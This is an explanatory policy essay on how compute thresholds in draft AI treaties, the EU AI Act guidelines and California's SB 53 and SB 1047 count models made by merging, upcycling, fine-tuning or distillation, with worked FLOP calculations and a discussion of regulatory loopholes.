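# Merging separately trained AI models and how compute limits should count them

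## Training compute, thresholds and the main ways of merging models

Model merging combines several separately trained AI models into one. Developers use it to pool skills, such as those of a model trained on mathematics and a model trained on legal texts, and the simplest methods take almost no computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties and finds that most would regulate advanced AI models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers who adopt such a rule need a way to count a merged model, which has no training run of its own.

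*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would require states to ban every training run above a compute threshold of 10^24 operations. Suppose a developer carries out ten runs of 9 × 10^23 operations each, then averages the ten resulting models into one with negligible extra compute. Each run stays under the threshold, but the merged model took 9 × 10^24 operations to produce, nine times what the treaty allows in a single run.

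A treaty could assign a merged model the total training compute of its parent models, the models whose weights were combined to make it (a summed-parent rule). It could instead count only the compute used in a given run or modification, and ignore the compute used to train the starting weights (an added-compute rule). Or regulators could test what the merged model can do instead of counting its compute.

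### Training compute as a measure

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, warns against confusing this quantity with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. A dense language model uses all its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) on every token, which is a word or a piece of one. For such a model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

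training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. Calculating how to correct each parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of each run in the example above.

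Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives several reasons for setting limits on training compute rather than on the abilities people fear. Training compute correlates with capability through scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers use more compute to train them. Anyone who knows the size of the model and its dataset can calculate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Using more compute costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. The limit is also hard to evade, because with a given architecture and algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model.

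Merging weakens that last reason. The developer in the example uses no less compute overall, and each figure is low only because the runs are counted separately.

Training compute also has weaknesses as a measure that are unrelated to merging. Critics cited by Scholefield and colleagues point out that scaling laws are empirical observations, and people disagree over whether to count only the first long training run or also later refinement and use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability threefold each year, so a fixed threshold allows stronger models over time. Heim therefore treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model, not as the whole basis for regulating it. The MIRI draft relies on the threshold much more, since crossing it means a ban. Its drafters say they would rather limit capability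 directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

### What the MIRI draft counts as a training run

Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". A gradient-based method calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors, and developers train nearly all language models this way. Scher and colleagues give as examples pre-training (the first long run on a large dataset), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters".

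Article IV requires states to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, a state must report it to an international technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The drafters calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

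A web version of MIRI's treaty is on the site of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its Article II defines a training run in the same way, and its Article IV sets the same numerical limits. Approval is looser, because a run may go ahead if the international authority has not responded within 30 days, unless the authority has asked for more time.

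Under this wording, a plain average is not a training run. Averaging ten models of 30 billion parameters takes nine additions and one division per parameter, or about 3 × 10^11 operations, which is less than it takes to train one of those models on two tokens. More importantly, averaging does not optimize anything. The developer picks a formula and applies it once, without looking at any data.

A search over merge recipes is a closer case, and the definition may well cover it. The developer tries many mixtures, giving more weight to one parent or another, scores each result on a test and keeps the best. That looks like a search method which optimizes parameters, and the mixing proportions are hyperparameters in the usual sense of settings that a developer chooses from outside. Including the search would add little to the count, though. Scoring needs only two operations per parameter for each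 token, so scoring a thousand mixtures of the 30-billion-parameter models on a million tokens each would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the 10^22 reporting line.

Further training of an assembled model is plainly a training run, but it is unclear which ban applies. The draft defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", and the parent models have all been pre-trained, which suggests the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. A developer could reply that the assembled network is a new model, that some of its parts have never been trained, and that the 10^24 limit applies. The commentary adds to the uncertainty, because Scher and colleagues write there that they mean the lower cap for models that exist before the treaty takes effect. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many with openly released weights. They accept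 that people will keep using these models and want the cap to prevent large modifications. Simply averaging two such models falls outside the cap because it involves no training.

The draft has no clause on merged models, on splitting a run into several, or on adding up compute across runs. It does address other kinds of splitting. Article V forbids states to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring, and Article VIII holds each state responsible when a project divides prohibited research between countries. Article VIII also restricts research into distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities and into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That restriction might stop someone from developing a new merging technique to evade the thresholds, but it would not obviously stop someone from applying an existing one.

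Inspectors would still know about the ten runs in the example, because each uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP and therefore needs approval, which they can refuse. The technical body can also require tests of the finished models, or pause a whole class of runs if monitoring finds worrying abilities. But the inspectors have no instruction to add the ten figures together. A thousand runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would use the same total compute, and developers would not have to report any of them, so inspectors would not even have the figures to add. Whether a thousand small models can be merged into a formidable one is a separate question.

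### Limits in other proposals, and in law

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement. Four of them specify thresholds: the MIRI draft and the 2025 versions of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). Two of the four also limit the speed of computing clusters, which restricts how quickly anyone could carry out a forbidden run. The MIRI draft also requires monitoring of clusters above a certain size.

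| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

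The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and older proposals widen the range further. Scholefield and colleagues list a cap of 10^21 FLOP that Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023, and one of 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. If a ban at 10^27 FLOP counted each training run separately, ten permitted parent models could together contribute 9 × 10^27 FLOP to a merged model. One proposal in the comparison does seem to cover merging directly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, without specifying a FLOP figure.

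As of October 2026, no international agreement in force limits training compute. Scholefield and colleagues say many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own proposed agreement does not exist. So far, only individual jurisdictions have written compute thresholds into law, and crossing one triggers duties rather than a ban. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting duties at 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

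### How developers combine models

Weight averaging is the simplest method. Each parameter of the merged model is a weighted mean of the matching parameters of its parents, so the parents must share an architecture, and the merged model is no larger or slower than one of them. Developers usually take one earlier model, called a common ancestor or seed model, train copies of it further in different ways, and average the results.

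An ensemble leaves the parent models unchanged. The operator runs them side by side on the same text and combines the probabilities that each assigns to the next token. This needs no training, but the operator has to run every model every time. Because an ensemble creates no new set of weights, a rule that applies to models may not cover it, even though the user sees a single system.

Other methods combine the parents into a larger network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many expert blocks and a small router, which sends each token to a few of them. Most of the network is inactive for any given token, so the formula for training compute counts only the active parameters. Developers usually train such a model as a whole, but they can also assemble one from several dense models trained separately, each mainly on one domain. They place the corresponding layers of these models side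 by side as expert blocks, average the layers that the blocks will share, and train the router, often together with the rest of the network, until the parts work together. That last stage is a training run on any reading of the MIRI draft, though it may be small compared with the runs that produced the experts.

Upcycling begins with one trained dense model. The developer copies some of its layers several times to form the expert blocks, adds a router and continues training, during which the initially identical copies specialise. The original training run produced the starting weights, but a rule that counts only added compute would leave out the compute used in that run.

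Distillation transfers abilities without transferring weights. A developer has one or more existing models, the teachers, produce text or probabilities and trains a new model, the student, to imitate them. The student can have a different architecture from its teachers. Its training FLOP are counted as in any other run, and the teachers' compute influences the student only through the data. A summed-parent rule that counted only models whose weights were reused would miss distillation entirely. A rule that also counted models whose outputs were used as training data would need to specify how to treat the large amount of model-written text in modern training sets.

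### The recovery ratio

Nine times the permitted compute does not necessarily buy a model nine times over the limit in any sense that matters. Averaging might preserve nearly everything that the ten parents learned, or it might produce something no better than any one of them. A rule-maker needs a number for this. The recovery ratio compares the merged model with a single run:

recovery ratio = compute of a single run that would match the merged model ÷ once-only count of its lineage

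A model's lineage is the record of which models it was made from, and how. The once-only count adds up the training runs in that record, counting each run once even if several parents descend from it. In the opening example the ten parents share no training runs, so the count is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is 0.1 if the merged model only matches one parent, and 1 if it matches a model trained in a single run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In the second case, the developer has used averaging to obtain a model that the treaty forbids anyone to train. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a ratio of one third would match a run of that size.

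The count changes a lot when the parents share an ancestor. Suppose the developer first trains a seed model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then makes ten copies and trains each with another 10^23, the most the post-training cap allows. Each parent again took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the ten totals add up to 9 × 10^24, but that sum counts the seed's training ten times. Counting it once gives 8 × 10^23 + 10 × 10^23 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much. Even perfect recovery would then produce a model at less than twice the limit.

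The ratio affects which rule is better. If it is typically close to 1, summing the parents' compute describes the merged model fairly, and an added-compute rule leaves a loophole in the treaty. If ten unrelated parents typically recover little more than 0.1, summing overstates the merged model almost tenfold and would ban many models no stronger than legal ones. Matching a run at the limit would be harder with small parents below the reporting line. A thousand of them at 9 × 10^21 FLOP would have to recover about 0.11 of their total, making the merged model equivalent to one trained with more than a hundred times the compute of each parent.

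Measuring the ratio takes care because the single run in the numerator is usually hypothetical. Researchers have to estimate its compute from how comparable models, trained with similar data and algorithms, improve as compute increases. The estimate also depends on the test they choose. For example, a merged model might match a single run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP on mathematics problems but barely match one of 10^24 FLOP on general text.

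## The case for counting the compute of every parent model

A summed-parent rule doesn't need the recovery ratio, because it applies the limit to the parents' total compute, whatever the merged model can do. The main official text that takes this approach is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. Under paragraph 121, if a developer made a model by merging or averaging weights, or started training from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total.

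The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers, the Act's term for those who develop a model and put it on the market. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which may be a mistake for 2025.

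### What the European guidelines count

Paragraph 118 distinguishes two counts of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the count includes only the operations that contribute directly to updating its parameters. Providers use this narrower figure to judge whether their model is general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers must use a broader, cumulative figure to determine whether a model passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

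Paragraph 121 concerns only the cumulative figure, so it is unclear whether a merged model's parents count towards the 10^23 test. A provider could argue that averaging updates no parameters. The Commission could answer that the parents' training updated the parameters the provider averaged.

The cumulative figure comes from recital 111 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The recital covers whatever a developer does to make a model more capable before deploying it, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. The European Commission draws from this the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Under this rule, if a provider uses a model to generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because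 the provider needed all of them to make the selection.

Under paragraph 122, providers may leave out the compute used for model evaluations, for experiments that helped only because people learnt something from them, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of any model that served as a teacher in distillation. The Commission calls such a teacher a "parent model", although the student inherits none of its weights.

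This last exclusion makes a large difference. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who continues training its weights starts the count at that figure and reaches the threshold after another 10^24. A second developer uses the model to generate a trillion tokens of private text, which takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on that text, which takes another 6 × 10^22. The second developer's cumulative total is 2.6 × 10^23, less than 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original model.

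The Commission does not explain why it leaves out teacher models. It excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, and it may have left out teachers for a similar practical reason. Developers copy weights deliberately, but text written by other models ends up in many training sets whether or not the developer intends it.

### Why include the parents

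The most direct argument is that somebody used the compute, and the merged model's abilities come from it. Anthony Aguirre defines this idea formally in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*. For any output of an AI model, he defines a "compute causal graph", the set of earlier computations whose results, if different, could have changed that output. To find them, an accountant would work backwards from the output through the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the accountant would trace that model's training too, stopping only where a person had significantly changed the input. A model's training compute is then the total number of operations in its graph.

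Aguirre's definition clearly covers merging, although he does not mention it. Changing a parameter in one parent changes the average, so the training of every parent is part of the graph. In his examples, he assigns a fine-tuned model the compute of the model it started from and a distilled model the compute of its teacher. His accounting of distillation is therefore stricter than the Commission's.

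Aguirre leaves out trial models that a person examined and discarded, as the Commission leaves out experiments that only taught people something. Suppose a developer trains thirty candidate models and merges the best ten. If a person picked the ten, Aguirre's rule omits the other twenty. If a program picked them by test score, a different score for a rejected model could have changed the selection, so his rule seems to count all thirty. The Commission's example of the 100 samples suggests counting all thirty, but its exclusion of failed experiments suggests counting only ten.

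Supporters can also argue that the compute total is available early. The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins, and to keep tracking it for as long as the model is in use. This is easier in one respect for a merged model, because the parents have already finished training and a developer who trained them can add up the figures from its own records. For somebody else's model, the developer can estimate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, if these are public. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. A regulator could therefore refuse a merge before there was a merged model to test.

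If the Commission ignored parent models, a developer could avoid the European threshold by splitting up its training. It could average ten models that each fall just short of the threshold, as in the MIRI example, or stop a single run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save the weights and call the continuation a new model. Paragraph 121 covers both cases because it applies to starting weights as well as merged ones.

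In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) also want developers to count compute spent upstream of a model, so that they have fewer ways to game a threshold. But they would exempt openly available resources, except for the developer's own recent releases. Without that exception, a developer could publish a parent model and then reuse it without counting it. The Commission makes no allowance for open weights in paragraph 121. The difference would matter under a treaty because many of the strong existing models are open. Under the exemption, a developer could merge ten open models released by others and count only the compute added afterwards.

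### Correcting for the compute that reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) think that a plain total of compute can be too low. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written before the Commission published its guidelines, they look for techniques that let a developer reach a given level of ability with less training compute. They borrow the idea of "adjusted compute", in effect the numerator of the recovery ratio, from Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI.

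One of the techniques is model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger network. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute compared with training from scratch. They suggest a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models instead of 10^25, or 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest saving.

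They propose a bigger correction for what they call model reuse, which covers distillation and two reinforcement learning methods in which new agents learn from existing ones. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute developers need by up to a factor of ten, and would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP. Alternatively, regulators could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. The proposals do not cover averaging or merging weights, so neither correction applies directly to merged models, although expansion resembles upcycling.

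The evidence for the factor of ten is thin. Several of the distillation results that Pistillo and Villalobos cite compare the sizes of the student and teacher models, which does not show that the two are equally capable. In the comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, or a factor of 2.5. One reinforcement-learning experiment did come close to ten, with agents needing 9.58 times fewer steps to match others trained from scratch. The studies are from 2024 or earlier, and those on expansion mostly used small models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

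Their correction for fine-tuning has the opposite effect, because it would excuse small additions. They use the scaling law from a 2022 study of the language model Chinchilla to calculate how much extra training produces an improvement that a test can reliably detect. Measured loss (a model's average prediction error) varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent. Under the scaling law, this takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up and recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, whether in one round or several. Under a treaty, this would raise the question, which they did not have to answer, of whether several copies of one model, each fine-tuned by less than 15 per cent and then merged, should count as several rounds.

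### Counting a shared ancestor once or several times

When parents share an ancestor, drafters of a summed-parent rule have to choose between counting the ancestor's compute once for each parent and counting it only once overall. Branch-Train-MiX, a method for assembling separately trained experts into a mixture-of-experts model, is a good example. Its developers started from a seed model with 7 billion parameters. Training such a model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. They used four copies of the seed as parents, leaving one unchanged and training the other three on a further 453 billion tokens in total, which takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

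| Compute | Adding whole parents | Once-only count |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 4 × 8.4 × 10^22 = 3.36 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Further training of three copies | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Total before joint fine-tuning | about 3.6 × 10^23 | about 1.0 × 10^23 |

Jointly fine-tuning the assembled model adds the same amount to both totals. Adding whole parents gives a total about three and a half times the once-only count, a gap far larger than the 30 per cent error that the Commission tolerates. If a developer followed the same recipe with thirty times the compute, adding whole parents would give about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The once-only count would give 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

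In general, the excess is the seed's compute multiplied by one less than the number of parents. It can be absurdly large when developers average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in a single run. Ten checkpoints from near the end of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would add up to almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developer used only about a tenth of that.

Paragraph 121 does not make clear which total the Commission wants. Providers must include the compute used to train "the combined model weights", but the guidelines contain no example with a shared ancestor. The phrase could also refer either to the weights that went into the merge or to those that came out. The Commission presumably means the weights that went in, because a plain average takes almost no compute and the other reading would leave providers almost nothing to count.

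Counting a shared run only once fits the rest of the text better. The Act refers to the amount of computation used, and Branch-Train-MiX needed only one seed run. Paragraph 23 also supports this reading, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it would be odd to count the run several times for that model. Aguirre's definition leads to the same answer, because a set contains each computation only once, though he does not make this point himself.

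The earlier wording better supported counting the full compute of every parent. Under the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), providers were to include the compute that trained "the original models", with the mixture-of-experts (MoE) technique as an example. The final text refers instead to the combined weights and gives merging and averaging as examples. An assembled MoE model still seems to fall under the paragraph, since its developer combines existing weights and uses them to initialise a new network. The Commission did not explain the change, so it would be rash to treat it as a decision in favour of the once-only count.

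Counting a shared ancestor's compute only once is harder in practice than adding the parents' full totals. Adding the totals requires one figure for each parent, but to avoid double counting, a regulator must also know which parents share an ancestor and how much compute that ancestor took. A treaty could make the larger total the default and let developers lower it by proving shared ancestry, which would give them a reason to keep records.

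### When parent compute is wasted

The main weakness of the once-only count is that it still treats every parent's compute as equally useful to the merged model. Two parents trained on mostly the same text may have learned mostly the same things, yet the rule counts both runs in full. It also ignores the age of the parents' training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 achieved about as much as one of 4 × 10^22 FLOP would in 2026, but merging the older model with a new one would still add the full 10^24 FLOP to the total.

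Adding up the compute of a lineage can also understate the result. In one of the expansion experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the grown models needed about half the compute of models trained from scratch, and training the small starting model took only 1 per cent of the total. That implies a recovery ratio of roughly 2, so the sum would be too low by half.

Ordinary compute thresholds have the same flaw, as defenders can point out, because developers can also waste compute in a single run. But nobody plans a large run expecting to waste most of it, while a merge can add a parent's entire training compute to a model's count and add almost nothing to its abilities.

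How much this matters depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Under the AI Act, a provider can rebut the presumption by sending the European Commission benchmark results, forecasts and technical details to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider of a weak merged model could therefore seek an exemption, though it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Providers may need this process often even without merging. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

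The MIRI draft bans training runs above its limit, so adding a summed-parent rule would ban merged models that exceed the limit only because their compute is overcounted. If merging recovers very little, the merged model is only slightly better than its best parent, which remains legal, so the ban takes away only that small improvement. The developer also loses the convenience of having several skills in one model, which is often the reason for merging.

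This drawback grows when people merge models that are themselves merges, as hobbyists do with open weights. Under either way of adding up compute, a model's count is at least as high as that of every model it descends from. Once a merged model is over the limit, every model later built from its weights is over the limit too, however weak it is.

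## The case for counting only newly added compute

Under an added-compute rule, each developer's count starts at zero, so a merged model does not inherit its parents' compute. Anyone may download two models and average them, however much compute the parents took, because averaging takes almost none. The MIRI draft already treats existing models this way, since its cap on post-training ignores compute previously used on a model. Versions of the same idea appear in Californian legislation and in the EU's test for people who modify other companies' models.

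### What developers know and what inspectors can see

A developer knows how much compute it has used, because it bought or rented the chips, but it may not know how much went into a model it downloaded. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the lobby register of the German parliament, includes this among its objections to the European Commission's plans. During its 2025 consultation, the Commission was considering a rule under which a modified model could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold based on the combined compute for the base model and the modification. But the draft code of practice at the time expected providers to disclose their compute only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, so a firm that modified somebody else's model might be unable to calculate the total.

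The paper also objects to the effect on models just under the threshold. Suppose a model took 9.999 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a small firm fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^21, a five-thousandth as much. The firm would take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. A developer in that position might skip a minor safety fix to stay below the threshold.

These points are fair, although the same paper wanted the threshold raised tenfold and argued for lighter duties on proprietary platforms. The missing figures are a smaller problem than they seem, because a modifier can often estimate them from published details and a regulator can supply defaults for the rest.

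Monitoring is a stronger argument for the rule. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and the company that owns the chips can see this without knowing where the starting weights came from. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have relied on such companies by requiring operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the bill whenever the customer used enough compute to do so. The duty would have applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

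Nobody could detect a merge this way. Averaging two models with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which such a cluster could do in roughly a billionth of a second. Most people who average models don't need a cluster. A regulator enforcing a summed-parent rule against them would have to rely on their own reports or on the websites where they publish the results, and those who neither reported nor published their merges would often escape the rule.

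By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists similar considerations that it must take into account, including whether people can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An added-compute rule gives developers early notice and is simple to apply. Outsiders can verify the count fairly well when a developer uses one cloud company, but less well when it spreads its runs over several.

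### How California treats modified models

The law under review is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. It counts compute in two ways that can give different answers. One count applies to a model and decides whether it is a "frontier model", meaning a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, reads this as a cumulative total.

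California's law counts compute more narrowly for a person than for a model. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another downloads it and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. On the cumulative reading, the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company has used more than 10^26, so it seems that neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to publish the transparency report that the law requires.

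Merging fits this wording badly, because the definition refers to one original training run and one preceding model. A company that trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and averages them could argue that the count includes one original run and a trivial modification, for a total of 6 × 10^25. The state could answer that the company used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to make the merged model, all of them its own. The state's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the definition doesn't settle which reading is correct.

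SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. The revenue figure includes affiliates (companies under common control), but the definition of a frontier developer does not similarly require adding up their compute. Two sister companies could each train one of the models to be merged and argue that neither had crossed the compute threshold. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may then need to pass another law.

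SB 1047 would have explicitly used added compute to decide how to treat modified models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with full duties. Smaller modifications would generally have produced a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

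The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Averaging exposes a model to no data, so averaging alone would never have made anyone a developer through fine-tuning. An average of two copies of a covered model would probably have been a derivative, because the list of derivatives included copies "subjected to post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". An average of ten models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each would not have been a derivative, because none of the ten was a covered model, and the bill had no instruction to add up their training compute.

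The list of derivatives also had an odd gap, because it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model in its own right nor a derivative. Whether or not the drafters intended this, it would have spared nearly every hobbyist.

| | SB 53 (in law) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
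| Line for a model | 10^26 operations, including later modifications | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Line for someone who modifies a model | 10^26 operations used by that person | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, on a covered model |
| Average of models that are each below the line | unclear | apparently outside |
| Several people acting together | no rule in the definition of a frontier developer | one "person" if they act in concert |

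The last row matters for any treaty that counts added compute, because the obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide the training between nominally separate developers. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to treat those developers as a single developer.

### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission also considers added compute when it decides who is responsible for a modified model. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model ordinarily becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains that if the modifier cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, or a third of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for those with systemic risk.

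The EU therefore counts a model's cumulative compute, under paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines, but uses added compute to test whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Someone who averages two downloaded models uses practically no compute and would not normally become a provider, even if the merged model's total passed 10^25 FLOP. Overcounting the parents' compute would then cause hobbyists less trouble than paragraph 121 alone suggests, though they cannot be sure of this. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the one-third threshold is only an indicative criterion and that other significant changes could also trigger a provider's duties. It is also unclear which of two parents is "the original model", or whether the other parent's training counts as part of the modification.

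A proportional cutoff also allows more added compute as models grow. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could add 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without exceeding a third of the original compute. In its April 2025 consultation, the European Commission had suggested a fixed cutoff for a company that modifies its own model. It was a third of the threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk, whatever the size of the original.

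According to Orrick, the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier has to add up successive changes. If each change used just under a third of the compute used to build the model it started from, the total would grow by a factor of nearly 4/3 each time. After eight changes, the total would be about (4/3)^8, or ten times the original, although no single change had exceeded the one-third threshold.

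### Merging by people who train nothing

Much merging of open models happens outside large companies. The usual tool is mergekit, a free program that reads a short recipe naming the parent models and the proportions to mix them in. It can work through the models piece by piece on an ordinary processor, so people can merge smaller models on a home computer. They then share the results on Hugging Face, the main website for open models, where others can download and merge them again.

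Some developers automate the choice of recipe. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI searched for recipes with an evolutionary algorithm, which produces each new batch by varying the most successful recipes so far. Sakana combined a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, and the merged model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. All the parents were fine-tuned versions of the same open model with 7 billion parameters. Parents in community merges typically share a base model in this way. Adding up the full training compute of each parent is least accurate in such cases, because it counts the base model's compute once for every parent.

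Take an open model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Two people each fine-tune a copy of the base model on a billion tokens, one for medicine and one for law, using 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP each. A third person averages the two copies. Adding the total training compute of both copies gives about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. Counting the base model's training only once gives 6.3008 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for the base model alone. The two fine-tuning runs together used 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.013 per cent of the compute used in the original run.

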